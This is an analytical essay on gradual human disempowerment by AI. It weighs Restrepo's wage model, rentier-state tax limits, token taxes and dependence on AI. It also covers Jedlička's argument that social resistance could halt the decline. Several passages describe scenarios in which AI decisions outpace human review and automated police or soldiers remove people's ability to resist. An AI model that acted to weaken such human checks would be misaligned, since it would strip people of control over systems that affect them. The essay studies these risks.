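Biological mutualisms suggest conditions to check in human–AI exchange. Nitrogen fertilizer makes rhizobia less useful to clover, acacias cut their rewards to ants when large herbivores disappear, and a reef fish that can't reach another cleaner has less power over the one it visits. These cases don't give a probability for human institutions, because people, unlike plants, can foresee a bad bargain, pass a law against it or redesign their partners. The Max Planck Society's *Symbiosis between humans and artificial intelligence?* describes the biologist Paul Rainey's idea that humans and AI could become so closely joined that their evolutionary futures are inseparable, but no one has measured such a trend.

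### A cheaper substitute for human work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every economically valuable job, given enough computing power. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). (He discloses that he sits on an Anthropic advisory council.) Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

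At that point, employing a person is worth only the computing power it saves:

wage ≤ A × C

Here C is the computing power needed to do the most demanding work the person can do, and A is the output that each unit of computing power produces. Wages stay above zero because computing power is still scarce. But labour's share of all income has a ceiling:

labour's share ≤ total C of all workers / (machines' computing power + total C of all workers)

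If 100 units of computing power could replace a worker, and each unit produces $500 a year, the worker earns at most $50,000 a year.

| Machines' computing power (illustrative) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 90,000 units | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 990,000 units | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

In Restrepo's long-run scenario, workers' income doesn't fall, but nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers. Scarce human effort limited output in the programming study described earlier, but in this scenario AI can do that work too.

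His figures suggest that the hardware for this is a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as those computers could. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and a machine may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job. Still, the collapse in labour's share depends on an enormous expansion of computing as well as on AI that can do every job.

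#### Whether workers would be poorer

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, work as they used to, and produce more there than the rest of the economy lost by their leaving. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raised output, so total wages can't be below their old level.

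This reasoning fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to compete with AI firms for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise. But a tenant who owns no land might not benefit, because the increase could come entirely from land income.

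Restrepo's model therefore suggests that people would be abandoned rather than exploited. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." People who kept enough land and energy could live as they had before AI. If AI firms outbid them for these resources, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would be worse off than if AI had never existed, even though nobody was exploiting them. In biological terms, this is closer to competition than to parasitism.

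Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) replied to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubting that workers' gains are assured. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the economy is already partly automated, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

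Thompson and colleagues also think some work will always need people, such as playing sports, because nobody would value a match in the same way if machines played it. But they show that an economy could keep growing without automating such work, as long as AI could do enough of the rest. Athletes might keep their incomes without this giving people in general any leverage over the economy.

Cost is the best reason to expect a slow change. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although the chips that run AI kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in many jobs it could already do. That estimate dates from 2024 and covers only visual tasks, so it is a weak guide to office work.

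People could also live on something other than wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power relative to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example doesn't show that the landowners became poor.

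### States that need fewer taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Charles Tilly, argue that rivalry between states helped ordinary people gain schooling and political rights. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had to educate its people and keep their support. If AI supplied the economic output and the weapons, governments could compete without doing either.

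The pressure to please citizens would end, but rival states would remain, unlike the browsing animals that researchers fenced out in Kenya. Rivalry between states could speed the change, because a government that relied on human soldiers and officials might lose to one that didn't.

Taxes are the easiest part to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

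maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 per cent of income, the tax can raise at most 46 per cent of GDP. If capital receives 90 per cent, the maximum is just under 10 per cent, so a government would have to find most of its money elsewhere.

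Oil-rich countries offer the nearest real evidence. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. Its rulers don't need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, discusses the equivalent danger from AI and is named after the "resource curse" that many economists associate with oil.

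Irwin and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia has spent much of its oil money on jobs, subsidies and public services for its citizens while giving them little say in government. It is better evidence that people lose influence when the state doesn't need their taxes than that they become destitute.

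Norway is the usual counterexample. It has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s, saved much of the money in a public fund and remained a democracy. But it had free elections and a capable civil service before the oil arrived, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large outside income. No country has tested whether they would survive if the state needed no workers, because even the harshest rentier states need human soldiers, police and officials.

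The treatment of pensioners suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners pay little tax on earnings and don't serve in armies, yet they have kept their votes and pensions in many democracies. Their position is safer than that of a population without work, though, because most workers have elderly relatives and expect to retire themselves.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. At a 10 per cent rate, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar it billed for final use. Each country would tax AI use within its borders, so countries without AI companies would also receive money. This could fill the gap in revenue, but a state that depended on AI taxes would face the risk described in the rentier argument.

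Whether the exchange becomes one-sided depends partly on who buys the AI services. Irwin and colleagues consider a period in which people earn a much smaller share of income but remain the main consumers. A government that taxed their purchases would have a reason to keep them able to spend. That reason would weaken if most of their money came from the government, because the government would mostly be taxing its own payments.

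### Weaker checks on bad service

To correct a bad deal, people have to notice it and be able to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could weaken both abilities. AI systems may make decisions too quickly and in too complicated a way for people to review without help from more AI. Boycotts do little damage when consumers have little money. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

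Cheating in AI billing can already be hard to detect. Companies usually charge by the token, but only they can see how many tokens their models used to produce an answer. Irwin and colleagues cite several papers showing that a company could therefore overstate the number and overcharge. The papers don't establish that companies are doing this.

Irwin and colleagues propose requiring the cloud companies that run the models to check the token count from outside. If that failed, they would base the tax on an average for that kind of model and, as a last resort, inspect the system itself. Such checks depend on the auditor's independence, and the cloud company is sometimes the same firm as the AI company. Customers can protect themselves more simply by comparing what different companies charge for the same finished task, which doesn't require counting tokens.

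That defence works as long as companies want customers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and therefore have no commercial reason to protect people. But unless AI systems own themselves, people would still own those companies and want things from them. The one-sided exchange would then be between a few owners and everyone else, and laws on ownership and voting could still change it.

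Overcharging is extraction, because it works only on people who can still pay. Automated policing could free a ruler from the fear of revolt, and that ruler could then either extract more from the population or ignore it.

### Fewer alternatives and more dependence

If enough work, news and social life passes through AI, people can find it too hard to do without, as with phones, even if they are free to refuse it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would make AI more necessary even before it takes over the work.

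Government payments meant to replace lost wages could deepen the dependence, because people would rely more on a state that needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the burden, since people who could no longer rely on the economy would have to rely entirely on their government's goodwill.

Emotional attachment could also make the exchange harder to leave. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. He expects talking robots to have stronger effects, and notes that companies will probably design the robots' personalities for profit. The experiment doesn't show that children came to prefer robots to people, and Jedlička acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence that such bonds replace human relationships in the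 long term.

Of the four changes, this one most clearly supports extraction. A company can raise prices or lower quality when its customers can't leave, and it has a reason to do so only because it still wants their money or attention. But what it can take depends on what they have. If AI had also replaced their work, the company would mostly be collecting money the government had given them.

Dependence alone doesn't lead to exploitation. People who need a lawyer can usually choose between several, and professional bodies can punish a dishonest one. Competition between AI companies could offer similar protection, as could open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't take back the downloaded copies, though users would still need chips and electricity. If people had lost the skills and institutions that AI replaced, cheaper or better alternatives might not restore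 their independence at once, an example of the hysteresis described earlier.

### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that in both, technology drives events while people look on.

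Jedlička expects people to act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could change politics before such AI exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break of this kind, strong enough to change how people develop or govern AI. People's reaction to a prediction that AI will take over could then keep it from coming true.

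Fear could lead to organised resistance, as it did when English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI now threatens include highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists".

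He thinks the results will differ between countries too. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese state controls its companies more tightly, so a worldwide loss of human influence is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They answer that countries which give up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens may fall behind those that don't.

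Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention in these scenarios, but he goes too far in suggesting that nothing in them would slow the decline. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They regard most such limits as stopgaps because companies and states would have strong reasons to evade them.

His historical cases also show that resistance is likely, but not that it succeeds. He offers no probabilities, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that a gradual loss of influence could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

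Both sides understate how much timing matters. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. People who want to own a share of computing power, or want legal limits on automated policing, have the best chance of getting them while companies need their work and governments need their taxes.
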